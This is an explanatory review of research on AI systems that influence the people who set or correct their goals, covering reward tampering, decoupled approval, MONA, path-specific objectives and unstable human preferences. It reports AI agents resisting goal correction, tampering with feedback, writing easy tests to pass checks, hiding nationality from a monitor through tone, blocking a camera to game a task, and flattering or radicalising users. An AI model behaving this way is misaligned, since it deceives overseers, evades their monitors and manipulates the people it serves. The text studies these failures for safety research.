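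The AI's goal can still change mid-task. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, it may push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Whether it tries to prevent the correction depends on whether its plans take the change of goal into account.

In the survey example, the AI's current goal before the reply is the mixture 0.2 A + 0.8 B. Suppose that pursuing either option scores zero by the other's standard. Pursuing A is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 by the mixture, and pursuing B is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. An AI that foresees the change of goal expects to pursue A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, which is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4.8 = 4.24 by the mixture. If it stops the survey, it keeps the mixture, pursues B for certain and expects 4.8, so it would give up as much as 0.56 points to stop the survey.

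If an AI ignores the change of goal when planning, it plans as if it will pursue B whatever the reply. It expects 4.8 points with or without the survey, so persuading people or blocking the survey would only lower its score. If the reply is "A", it drops B and pursues A. On the grid, such an agent doesn't step on the tiles that alter its reward, and it doesn't avoid the user as an agent that foresees the change does. The user therefore corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

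Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting people change it. An AI that foresees changes protects its current goal from both corruption and correction, while one that ignores them accepts both. The researchers add that some standard training methods may produce either kind of AI unintentionally. Q-learning may produce one that ignores changes, and some variants of a related method, SARSA, may produce one that takes them into account.

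Ignoring the change also makes the AI plan poorly. Until the reply arrives, it works only for B and may use up things it would need for A, much like the indifferent AI that sells its machinery. An AI that uses direct learning treats its goal as an unknown fact, so it would plan for both possibilities.

### Leaving out effects that run through people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the difficulty of deciding which political views are "right", as a designer must do before rewarding an AI for giving them to its users. They call a part of the world *delicate* if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily do harm there. People's preferences are one example. The price of an asset is another, since the law may forbid a trader to move it on purpose.

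The AI then counts only the benefits of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. It estimates what people's opinions would be if it took some default action, holds them at that value, and works out how good each available action would be. In symbols, the AI chooses the action *a* with the highest expected

U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the state of people's opinions under the default action, ā. In the survey example, the default is to leave people alone, so the AI keeps A's probability at 0.2 even when it evaluates the campaign. It expects 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 from campaigning and 6.8 from doing nothing.

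The AI would expect the same scores if its target were a counterfactual answer, but here the real reply still sets the goal. At its next decision, the AI also starts from people's opinions at that time. If people come to prefer A for their own reasons, the AI pursues A, whereas an AI whose target is what they would have said in its absence might not.

In a toy example, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent knocks the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate, so it evaluates the short path as if the person were still blocking it, and takes the long one. When the researchers made this agent act at random 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the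 short path because it was clear.

The same agent would exploit a change of opinion it had caused by accident. It takes current opinions as the starting point for each new decision, so its objective gives it no reason to reverse earlier damage.

The researchers also tested the objective on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics the system showed them, and those who clicked became more likely to return. The best-performing systems periodically replaced the worst. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty through good recommendations. Across 100 runs, three versions of the objective reduced the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

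They did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations changed people's preferences a little, since any exposure to a topic increased interest in it. Accurate recommendations changed preferences faster because they showed people the same topics repeatedly. The researchers therefore add a safety condition they call stability, which requires that actions not aimed at the delicate part be unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

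### Feedback on actions the AI did not take

An AI usually receives feedback only on what it has just done, so an action that corrupts the feedback also corrupts the evidence about that action. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. The robot can learn the value of standing in the shower only by standing there, so it never gets a reading that contradicts the faulty one. The paper proves that a robot can perform almost as badly as possible even if it treats the reward merely as evidence and very few places give false readings.

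The proposed remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one situation while it is in another. Suppose at most *q* situations corrupt the feedback. The agent can learn the true reward of every situation if it can observe each one either from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different situations. In the second case, most of the reports must be correct. If the AI's campaign could distort replies in at most one town, reports from three towns would be enough.

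But the majority rule works only if all the correct reports agree. That should be true of three thermometers measuring the temperature of a room, but three towns may honestly disagree about A and B. The theorem therefore fits a survey about an existing fact better than one in which people's answers create the goal. The researchers also limit the argument mainly to faulty sensors, and say that mistaken or irrational human feedback probably needs different assumptions.

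*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a person to rate the other, and training updates the policy using only that rating.

For example, an assistant might be equally likely to report honestly or to flatter its user. The user's true rating would be 3 for honesty and 1 for flattery, but when the assistant flatters the user, any rating the user gives at the time rises by 5. In ordinary training, flattery earns 6 and honesty earns 3, so the assistant learns to flatter. With decoupled feedback, the assistant is flattering the user half the time whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 2.5 on average. Honesty then earns 5.5 and flattery 3.5, so the assistant learns to be honest.

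The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collected apples. The simulation stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, so agents could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback an agent saw differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
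| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval agents also looked only one step ahead, and most of the drop in tampering came with the combination of approval and this shorter lookahead. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the rate of an agent that had no feedback to corrupt. The detector did not help because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. For most methods, these results are averages over two training runs. The approval ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, and real people would be less reliable.

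The method's guarantee holds only if tampering raises or lowers every rating by the same amount. Suppose flattery raises only the user's rating of flattery. Honesty still averages 3, but flattery now averages 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the assistant learns to flatter. Decoupling would likewise not stop a persuasion campaign that makes people keener on A but not on B. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption violate their assumption.

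### Rewarding one step at a time

The AI loses a point when it runs the persuasion campaign and benefits only later, when it pursues A. An AI trained to consider only the reward for its current step has no reason to run the campaign. It also has no reason to take useful actions that bring rewards only later, so *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses an overseer who considers long-term effects when approving the AI's actions.

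Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its current reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. MONA trains it to maximise

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward for an action and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much that action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens next. For the survey, the campaign earns −1 plus the overseer's approval, so the AI learns to campaign only if the overseer thinks that campaigning is a good idea.

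The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback at each step. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that its code could easily pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model earned lower rewards during training but wrote better code. This setting is the closest of the three to the survey problem because the tests the model writes help set the standard for its code.

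In the second setting, the same kind of model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect it.

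The third setting was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored by pushing both into the hole, but the MONA agent did not. Because this setting allowed longer plans, the researchers could also vary the quality of the approval. With poor approval, an agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but there was often still a range of planning lengths at which it did so without blocking the camera.

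MONA stops working if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the decision-maker finished each task, and its result was used as the approval rating. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, so nationality affected decisions again. An overseer of the survey would make the same mistake by rating the campaign by the AI's final score. Campaigning would score 8.6 and leaving people alone 6.8, so the overseer would approve the campaign.

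MONA also does nothing to prevent manipulation that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater that its action will turn out well. If asking a leading question and receiving the reply count as one step, the AI can benefit from asking it. Designers therefore need steps short enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how short that is for a very capable AI. Even then, MONA removes only the incentive that comes from training. A model that acquired its own goals in some other way might still manipulate people over many steps.

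MONA also reduces performance, because the agent does not learn good plans that the overseer cannot recognise. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that experts took for a blunder until the program won. In early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first. The tests with language models are good evidence that the incentive problem is real and that MONA can remove it, but they are weak evidence about long tasks because they had only two steps.

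### Answers the AI has no reason to protect

An AI with no reason to influence an answer may also have no reason to ask for it. With a settled target, the AI in the survey example would give up as much as 2 points for an accurate result. The indifferent AI expects 6 points whatever the reply, so it doesn't send the questionnaire if doing so would lose it 0.1 points and B is the default when no reply arrives. It also wouldn't give up any points to stop somebody else from rigging the result. Armstrong says that an AI indifferent to its off switch might dismantle the switch for its raw materials. He also mentions a concern, from a paper he wrote with Soares and others, that such an AI might build other agents without the part that lets people update the agents' values.

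Armstrong replies that designers should combine indifference with more active measures. They could add a preference for learning, which would upset the balance between answers, but by an amount they could calculate. In the survey, they could give the AI 0.5 points for any completed questionnaire. Either answer would then be worth 6.5 points, minus 0.1 for sending the questionnaire, so the AI would send it and still have no preference between A and B. However, the bonus rewards a completed questionnaire, not an honest one, and the AI might fill it in itself if that lost it fewer points. To reward honest answers, designers would need a way to identify them, and the AI would have a reason to fool whatever check they used.

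Side effects are harder to deal with, because the AI can change people's answers without trying to. Suppose it runs a news service to raise money, and the most profitable stories happen to make readers favour A. No method in this group makes the AI count that change in opinion as a loss. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions and can think critically. But they also describe a case where this fails, in which the content that most interests a user would also radicalise them. An AI that shows people what interests them would then push them all in one direction, even though it gains nothing from changing their views.

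The methods are still useful despite this objection. An AI that has an incentive to get a particular answer will search for the most effective way to get it, and will keep trying if people resist. An AI that changes answers by accident does neither, so people have a better chance of noticing the change and reversing it. This helps when designers can repeat the survey, but it helps less if the AI acts irreversibly on the first reply.

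### What each method must know about cause and effect

| Method | What the designers have to get right |
| --- | --- |
| Compensation | Which event counts as the answer, and how well the AI can expect to do after each one |
| Current goal, ignoring later changes | That the stored goal affects the world only through the AI's own actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on the stored goal itself |
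| Path-specific objective | Which parts of the world are delicate, what affects them, and how they would develop under the default action |
| Decoupled approval | That tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally |
| MONA | How large a step the overseer can judge, and whether any information about results reaches the approval rating |

The condition on the stored goal can fail if other people can read the goal, because the AI may then want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the AI foresees changes to its goal, the goal must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the AI may change the goal just to learn something from the user's reaction.

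The path-specific objective needs the most detailed causal knowledge. It scores the case in which the AI campaigns but people's opinions develop as though it had not. Designers can compare a trial with a campaign to one without, but they cannot run a trial that produces this combination. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot determine these effects, although a simulation can if its assumptions are right. The AI or its designers must also observe the delicate part, which is difficult when it consists of beliefs.

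Designers' mistakes have different consequences under path-specific methods and compensation. If designers misjudge how people's opinions would have developed, a path-specific AI makes worse decisions, but it still has no incentive to change those opinions as long as its actions cannot affect the estimate. With compensation, a mistake about the value of an answer immediately gives the AI an incentive to influence the answer. A path-specific AI becomes manipulative when designers are wrong about what to treat as delicate. For example, if they treat opinions as delicate but forget the list of respondents, the AI can send the questionnaire to people who already prefer A without changing anyone's opinion.

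## Accepting influence and deciding which kinds are legitimate

The designs so far are meant to remove either the AI's influence over its goal or its reasons to use that influence. But an AI that answers questions, teaches people and changes how they live will affect what they want, whatever its incentives. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a chatbot moved people's moral judgements in an intended direction, and the change lasted at least 14 days. Some researchers therefore accept that a useful AI will influence people, and try to work out which kinds of influence are acceptable.

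### Why fixing people's values involves a choice

Armstrong argues in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* that designers cannot avoid this kind of judgement. His main example is a 1950 survey that asked Americans whether communist journalists should be allowed to report freely from the United States, and whether American journalists should be allowed to do the same in the Soviet Union. When the question about communist journalists came first, 36 per cent supported them and 66 per cent supported the American journalists. When the order was reversed, 73 per cent supported the communist journalists and 90 per cent supported the American ones.

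Some respondents presumably had firm views about press freedom or national security. Armstrong thinks that most respondents held weak versions of both values, and that the first question brought one to mind more strongly than the other. He calls such values underdetermined and thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer was the real one.

If people's values depend on accidents such as the order in which questions are asked, a sufficiently powerful AI can control those values by controlling the accidents. But excluding everything that depends on accidents would leave too little to tell the AI what to do. The difficulty grows as the AI changes the world, because people will face disputes that nobody has a view on yet. Designers therefore have to settle matters that people have left open. There will be several safe ways to do this, and choosing between them is a value judgement. For example,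 when someone asks whether drunken behaviour reveals a person's true values, Armstrong replies by asking whether they want it to, which people will probably decide while sober.

One reader objected that designers shouldn't impose a consistent set of values on inconsistent people, and that the AI should instead present the world to them in ways they would approve of. Armstrong answered that deciding how to do this amounts to choosing among their values, and that designers who want to preserve some vagueness have to write it into the AI's goal. Another reader thought people today have no right to bind the distant future, and that the world should always move towards the values of the beings alive at the time. An AI that followed this rule would have a reason to influence those values.

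### A decision process in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of the problem. The usual model of an AI's decisions, a Markov decision process, has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person rates the AI's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

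T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

which gives the probability of each combination of world state, *s*, and cognitive state after the AI takes action *a*. In practice, R_θ is whatever the best available method of learning preferences would report about the person in that state, including biases and passing moods that the method cannot remove.

To decide whether an AI has influenced someone, the researchers compare two forecasts of how the person's cognitive state will develop, one if the AI follows its policy and one if it does nothing. The policy *influences* the person if the forecasts differ. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so an AI rewarded only for acting unpredictably would have an influence incentive if its random actions happened to change people's views, even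 though the change itself earns it no reward.

A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. The researchers illustrate this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His ratings are:

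| Bob's state | AI shows the content | AI does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob's standard implies that the AI should never show the content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the other Bob's standard implies that it always should.

Suppose the AI rates each step by Bob's state at that step and adds up the ratings. Over a planning horizon of *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*, while always showing the content earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1). With two steps the totals are 20 and 0, so the AI leaves Bob alone. With three steps they are 30 and 100, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. It does the same at any longer horizon, because the later gains outweigh Bob's initial objection.

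Carroll and colleagues argue that defending this result on the grounds that Bob ends up more satisfied assumes designers can add up ratings from different versions of a person as if they were on one scale. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by exaggerating. Over ten steps, he would have to report a loss of more than 800 instead of 100. But the conspiracy theorist could then exaggerate in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

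Another suggestion is to treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the world and use a single reward function that depends on both his state and the rest of the world. The designers still have to specify which version of Bob rates the action that changes him. If they choose Bob as he is at that moment, they get the objective that leads the AI to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Until they choose a version, they have not given the AI a goal.

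Bob's ratings alone are not enough to decide whether the AI should influence him. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges at first, but once she has some energy she is glad of them and wants them whenever she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy content. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet any rule based only on the ratings and the effects of each action must treat them the same way.

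### Eight objectives

The researchers compare eight ways to choose the standard. The table's third column assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that the AI plans for more than two steps, except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | Whose standard rates each step | What the AI does with Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Shows the content | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
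| Final reward | The person at the end | Shows the content | Earlier objections don't count, so any means of winning final approval will do |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Nothing | It can lock in early views, or change the person and leave them dissatisfied |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at that step without the AI | Nothing | It ignores improvements the AI makes possible, and can still reward influence |
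| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the AI must leave the natural course of their views unchanged | Nothing | It may allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Nothing | Influence that pays off at once remains, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers pick | Depends on their choice | The designers must make a value judgement, and the AI may still move the person away from that standard |
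| ParetoUD (unanimity) | Every standard the person could come to hold | Nothing | Any one of those standards can veto an action |

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time, and final reward to the usual training of chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. They suggest that this training could explain why chatbots flatter. The path-specific objectives that hold people's opinions at their default value are closest to natural shifts.

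### Changing people in order to satisfy them

An AI that judges everything by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can raise his aim only by making him anxious about dehydration. If it raises his aim to three, he drinks two, and his score by his initial preferences rises from −1 to 0. By his new preferences the score is −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

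The example is contrived, as the researchers admit. They take a more natural one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet and finds he hates it. The assistant keeps pushing him because it still judges by his old ambition, while he rates every later step at −10.

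The same objective can also make an AI prevent harmless changes. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a player comes to enjoy whichever job they do, delivering onions or delivering plates. If the player starts out caring only about plates, an AI that uses initial reward stops them from delivering an onion, even when the delivery would improve the team's score, because they might start to like the job. An AI that uses real-time reward pushes the player toward onions instead. The game needs three onions for each plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy, and the AI blocks the plates until the player delivers onions and learns to like it.

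Designers could measure people's preferences again from time to time, but this doesn't reliably undo the damage. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when they ask, he will say he wants to stay one.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

Since Bob is safe when the AI plans only two steps ahead, designers might try shortening the horizon to solve the problem, as MONA does. Carroll and colleagues prove that a long horizon can give an AI an incentive to influence a person. They consider a person with two possible cognitive states, who can never return to the first after the AI has moved them to the second, in a world without chance. If the AI can get more reward per step, on average over the long run, in the second state than it ever could by leaving the person in the first, then an AI that uses real-time reward has an influence incentive once its horizon is long enough. Moving the person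 may sacrifice a lot of reward, but the AI loses that reward only once and benefits at every later step.

An AI with a short planning horizon, however, ignores the later harms of its influence. Clickbait gets a reader's attention immediately and loses their trust later, so an AI that plans one step ahead always chooses it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a system that plans further ahead may learn to addict its users, which a system with a short horizon could not do.

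There may not be a single threshold. In one of the researchers' examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9 for the third and one point less for each step after that. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, deliberately artificial example, influence is best whenever the number of steps is odd. Designers who want to use the horizon as a safeguard therefore need to know which kinds of influence are possible and at which horizons each one is the better choice.

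### Requiring every reward function to agree

One reader of Armstrong's post mentioned a legend that the ancient Sumerians reconsidered their sober decisions while drunk, and their drunken ones while sober, and acted only when both selves agreed. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar rule. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standard of cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it cannot improve by any standard without making it worse by another. The rule allows influence, but only if every version of the person would rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction.

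Inaction always passes the test, and it is often the only option that does. Each time the AI shows Bob the content, natural Bob's rating is 110 points below the 10 he would have given inaction. Nothing the AI does later can make up for this loss, so only inaction is acceptable to both Bobs. The same is true of Diana, so the trainer never nudges her. Adding more possible cognitive states makes the test harder to pass, since an action must be acceptable under every one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

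The rule can also be too permissive, since it lets the AI frighten Charlie into raising his aim to three. Every version of him prefers the result, because he would rather drink two units than one whether his aim is two, three or four. Each version compares the outcomes by its own standard, and none considers the harm of making a calm Charlie anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly express people's preferences about being influenced, and suggest letting people rate changes from one cognitive state to another.

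### When the answer comes from many people

Carroll and colleagues think their model would extend easily to groups, with the group's combined preferences replacing one person's. But the combined preferences also depend on the three decisions Baum describes about who counts, how to measure their views and how to combine them. An AI can therefore change the result by influencing these decisions, without changing anyone's opinion.

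Suppose 45 people prefer A and 55 prefer B. If the AI finds a reason to exclude 11 supporters of B, A wins by 45 to 44. If it measures how strongly people feel instead of asking for a simple choice, and the supporters of A care twice as much, A wins by 90 to 55. It could also divide everyone into five districts of 20 and choose the option that wins the most districts. With 11 supporters of A in each of three districts and 6 in each of the other two, A wins three districts to two.

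Manipulation of this kind is hard to detect because there are good arguments for several rules. Political philosophers disagree about whether a vote should include everyone who must obey the decision or everyone it affects. Some favour one person, one vote, while others would give more weight to stronger feelings. Baum points out that designers could work out which defensible rule produces the result they want and cite the principle behind it. An AI could do the same if the specification let it choose the rule.

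Even after the designers fix the rules, others can affect who takes part. They can tell opponents the wrong voting day or run advertisements that discourage them from voting. If AI systems count as members of society, someone could copy the software many times and outvote everyone else. Baum also imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. The first country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of all living people, which gives the second a reason to kill the first country's population.

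Past violence affects who is alive today to be counted. Baum argues that the genocide of Indigenous peoples reduced the number of people whose traditions tend to place greater value on nonhumans and future generations. An AI that took the present population as its neutral starting point would preserve the effects of that violence, even if it manipulated no one. A default policy of inaction would also preserve them.

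### Tests of legitimate influence

Baum defines manipulation as any action that shifts society's combined values towards a result the actor prefers. This includes teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote, so he needs a way to separate good manipulation from bad. He suggests judging an action by whether society's laws and other existing collective decisions support it, by whether it improves the rules about who counts and how, or by an ethical theory that doesn't depend on what people value.

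Baum shows that the tests can give different results for killing one's opponents. If only living adults count, the killing breaks no rule about who counts, because the dead are no longer entitled to a vote. A democratic society's laws forbid it, but an authoritarian state's laws don't come from a collective decision. In such a state, the killing would be wrong only under the independent ethical theory, and Baum concludes that AI ethics should not rely on collective choice alone.

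Other proposals focus on how influence affects an individual. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends a ban on AI systems that "purposefully and materially" manipulate or distort preferences. It argues that a law that covers only behaviour could miss an AI that changes what someone wants now and so causes harmful behaviour much later. But a system that radicalises people as a side effect of showing them what interests them does not do so purposefully, and someone has to decide how large a change is material.

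In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish change in general, permissible change and outright manipulation, and emphasise people's wishes about how their own preferences change. For example, Charlie might accept advice about water but not want anyone to frighten him. But an AI could influence these wishes too. Armstrong expects most people's opinions about how to form values to be even more open to chance influences than their ordinary opinions, because people have thought less about how to form values.

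Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer the most detailed set of tests. Their AI tries to increase a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values must stay below a set limit.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of a set period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
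- **Bounded influence:** the AI must not move the person's preferences too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI must not be likely to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it must protect their ability to shape their own future.

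Coherence and endorsement are not enough to make influence legitimate. In another case from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant aims for her future satisfaction, and it can increase that more by soothing her worries about her health. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt. Her wants no longer conflict and she approves of the result, so both constraints are met. Kanwal and Tran would prefer an AI to adjust people's practical goals to fit their deeper commitments, but an AI can also satisfy a limit on conflict by weakening the deeper commitments.

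Epistemic integrity is a useful test because it separates Bob's case from Diana's, which their ratings could not do. Conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. But an AI can steer people without adding to their errors. In the survey example, the AI could correct every mistake that leads people to favour B and leave the mistakes that lead them to favour A uncorrected.

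Bounded influence would stop that if enough people changed their minds. It compares the expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, with those under the baseline, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]).

Here *d* is a measure of distance. The designers limit both Δ at each step and its total over time. If they measure distance as the difference in the probability that A wins, the persuasion campaign, which raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, has a distance of 0.7. A limit of 0.1 would forbid the campaign, but it would also forbid an honest explanation that changed as many minds. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary, so designers might compare an AI teacher with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing path includes addiction or violence, because the AI may have to intervene to preserve that person's agency.

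Each of these tests depends on a value judgement, such as which wants should give way, when to ask people whether they approve, or how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran agree, and don't claim that their five constraints are the only correct ones. But they argue that designers who ignore changing preferences also make such judgements, without stating them, whereas other people can examine and dispute an explicit constraint. This is a good reason to write the tests down, but it doesn't settle who should choose them. Leaving the choice to a vote would be circular, for the reason Baum gives.

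Baum suggests a hybrid to limit what someone could gain by manipulating the survey. The AI would mainly maximise the total quality of people's experience, and would follow society's values wherever this didn't significantly reduce that total. Designers would still have to defend this independent standard, and someone could manipulate it too, by altering how much sentient beings are able to experience.

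Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a definitive objective, but they are cautiously optimistic. People help friends, pupils and patients in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person's preferences should decide, so designers might aim for acceptable trade-offs too. The comparison is weaker for an AI that talks with millions of people and is far more persuasive than a friend or a teacher. Kanwal and Tran would make the requirements stricter as a system's influence grows. They would accept simple preference models for systems whose effects are small and brief, and ask for stronger guarantees when the effects are persistent and personalised. An AI that could talk to all the respondents before a survey that fixes its goal would need to meet some of the strictest requirements.

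## Do people's answers report views they already hold?

An AI can treat a survey as evidence about people's views only if people held those views before anyone asked. If they form a view while reading the question, whoever writes the question helps produce the answer. The philosophical argument that people's values are underdefined suggests that forming views this way may be common. Survey researchers and psychologists test for it by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions, and checking whether the answers change.

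### How the question affects the answer

In the American survey about foreign journalists, 36 per cent of respondents supported the communist journalists when the question about them came first, and 73 per cent did when it came second. If the two groups of respondents were otherwise alike, the order determined the answer for at least 37 per cent of people. At most 36 per cent would have supported the journalists in both orders, and at most 27 per cent would have opposed them in both.

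Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review sixty years of similar findings. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. In one well-known finding, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

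In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that the form of a question can even reverse a preference. For example, someone may choose the gamble that is more likely to pay out but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. An AI that asked this person which gamble they prefer would reach the opposite conclusion from an AI that asked how much each is worth to them. Slovic later concluded that people often don't already have a complete ranking of their options, and that they construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

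The political scientist Philip Converse found a more basic problem in 1964. When researchers asked the same people the same political questions months apart, the two sets of answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many respondents seem to have had no opinion and to have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. An AI can't learn anything about a person's values from a non-attitude, whereas a constructed preference at least reflects something the person cares about.

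### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two sets of ratings used in AI training research. In the first, PRISM, some people had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. In about 20 per cent of these pairs of ratings, the scores differed by at least 15 points. For the typical rater the share was 56 per cent, so the people who contributed the most pairs must have been more consistent than the rest.

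The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater scored a greeting and a polite reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. These 44 cases cannot show how common each problem is, since the researchers selected them for inconsistency. Classifying them was also a matter of judgement, since it depended largely on whether the content gave people anything to have a view about.

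In the second collection, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 per cent of the comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

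The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. So these errors need not cancel out in a large sample. Consistency alone doesn't make the stricter verdicts correct, though, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

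### What stays the same

Most ratings were fairly stable. In PluriHarms, ratings of equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of comparisons. In four other pairs, one request was clearly more harmful, and raters scored the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in only 7.9 per cent of comparisons. A survey used to choose between A and B needs only a ranking, so people whose scores vary may still rank the two reliably.

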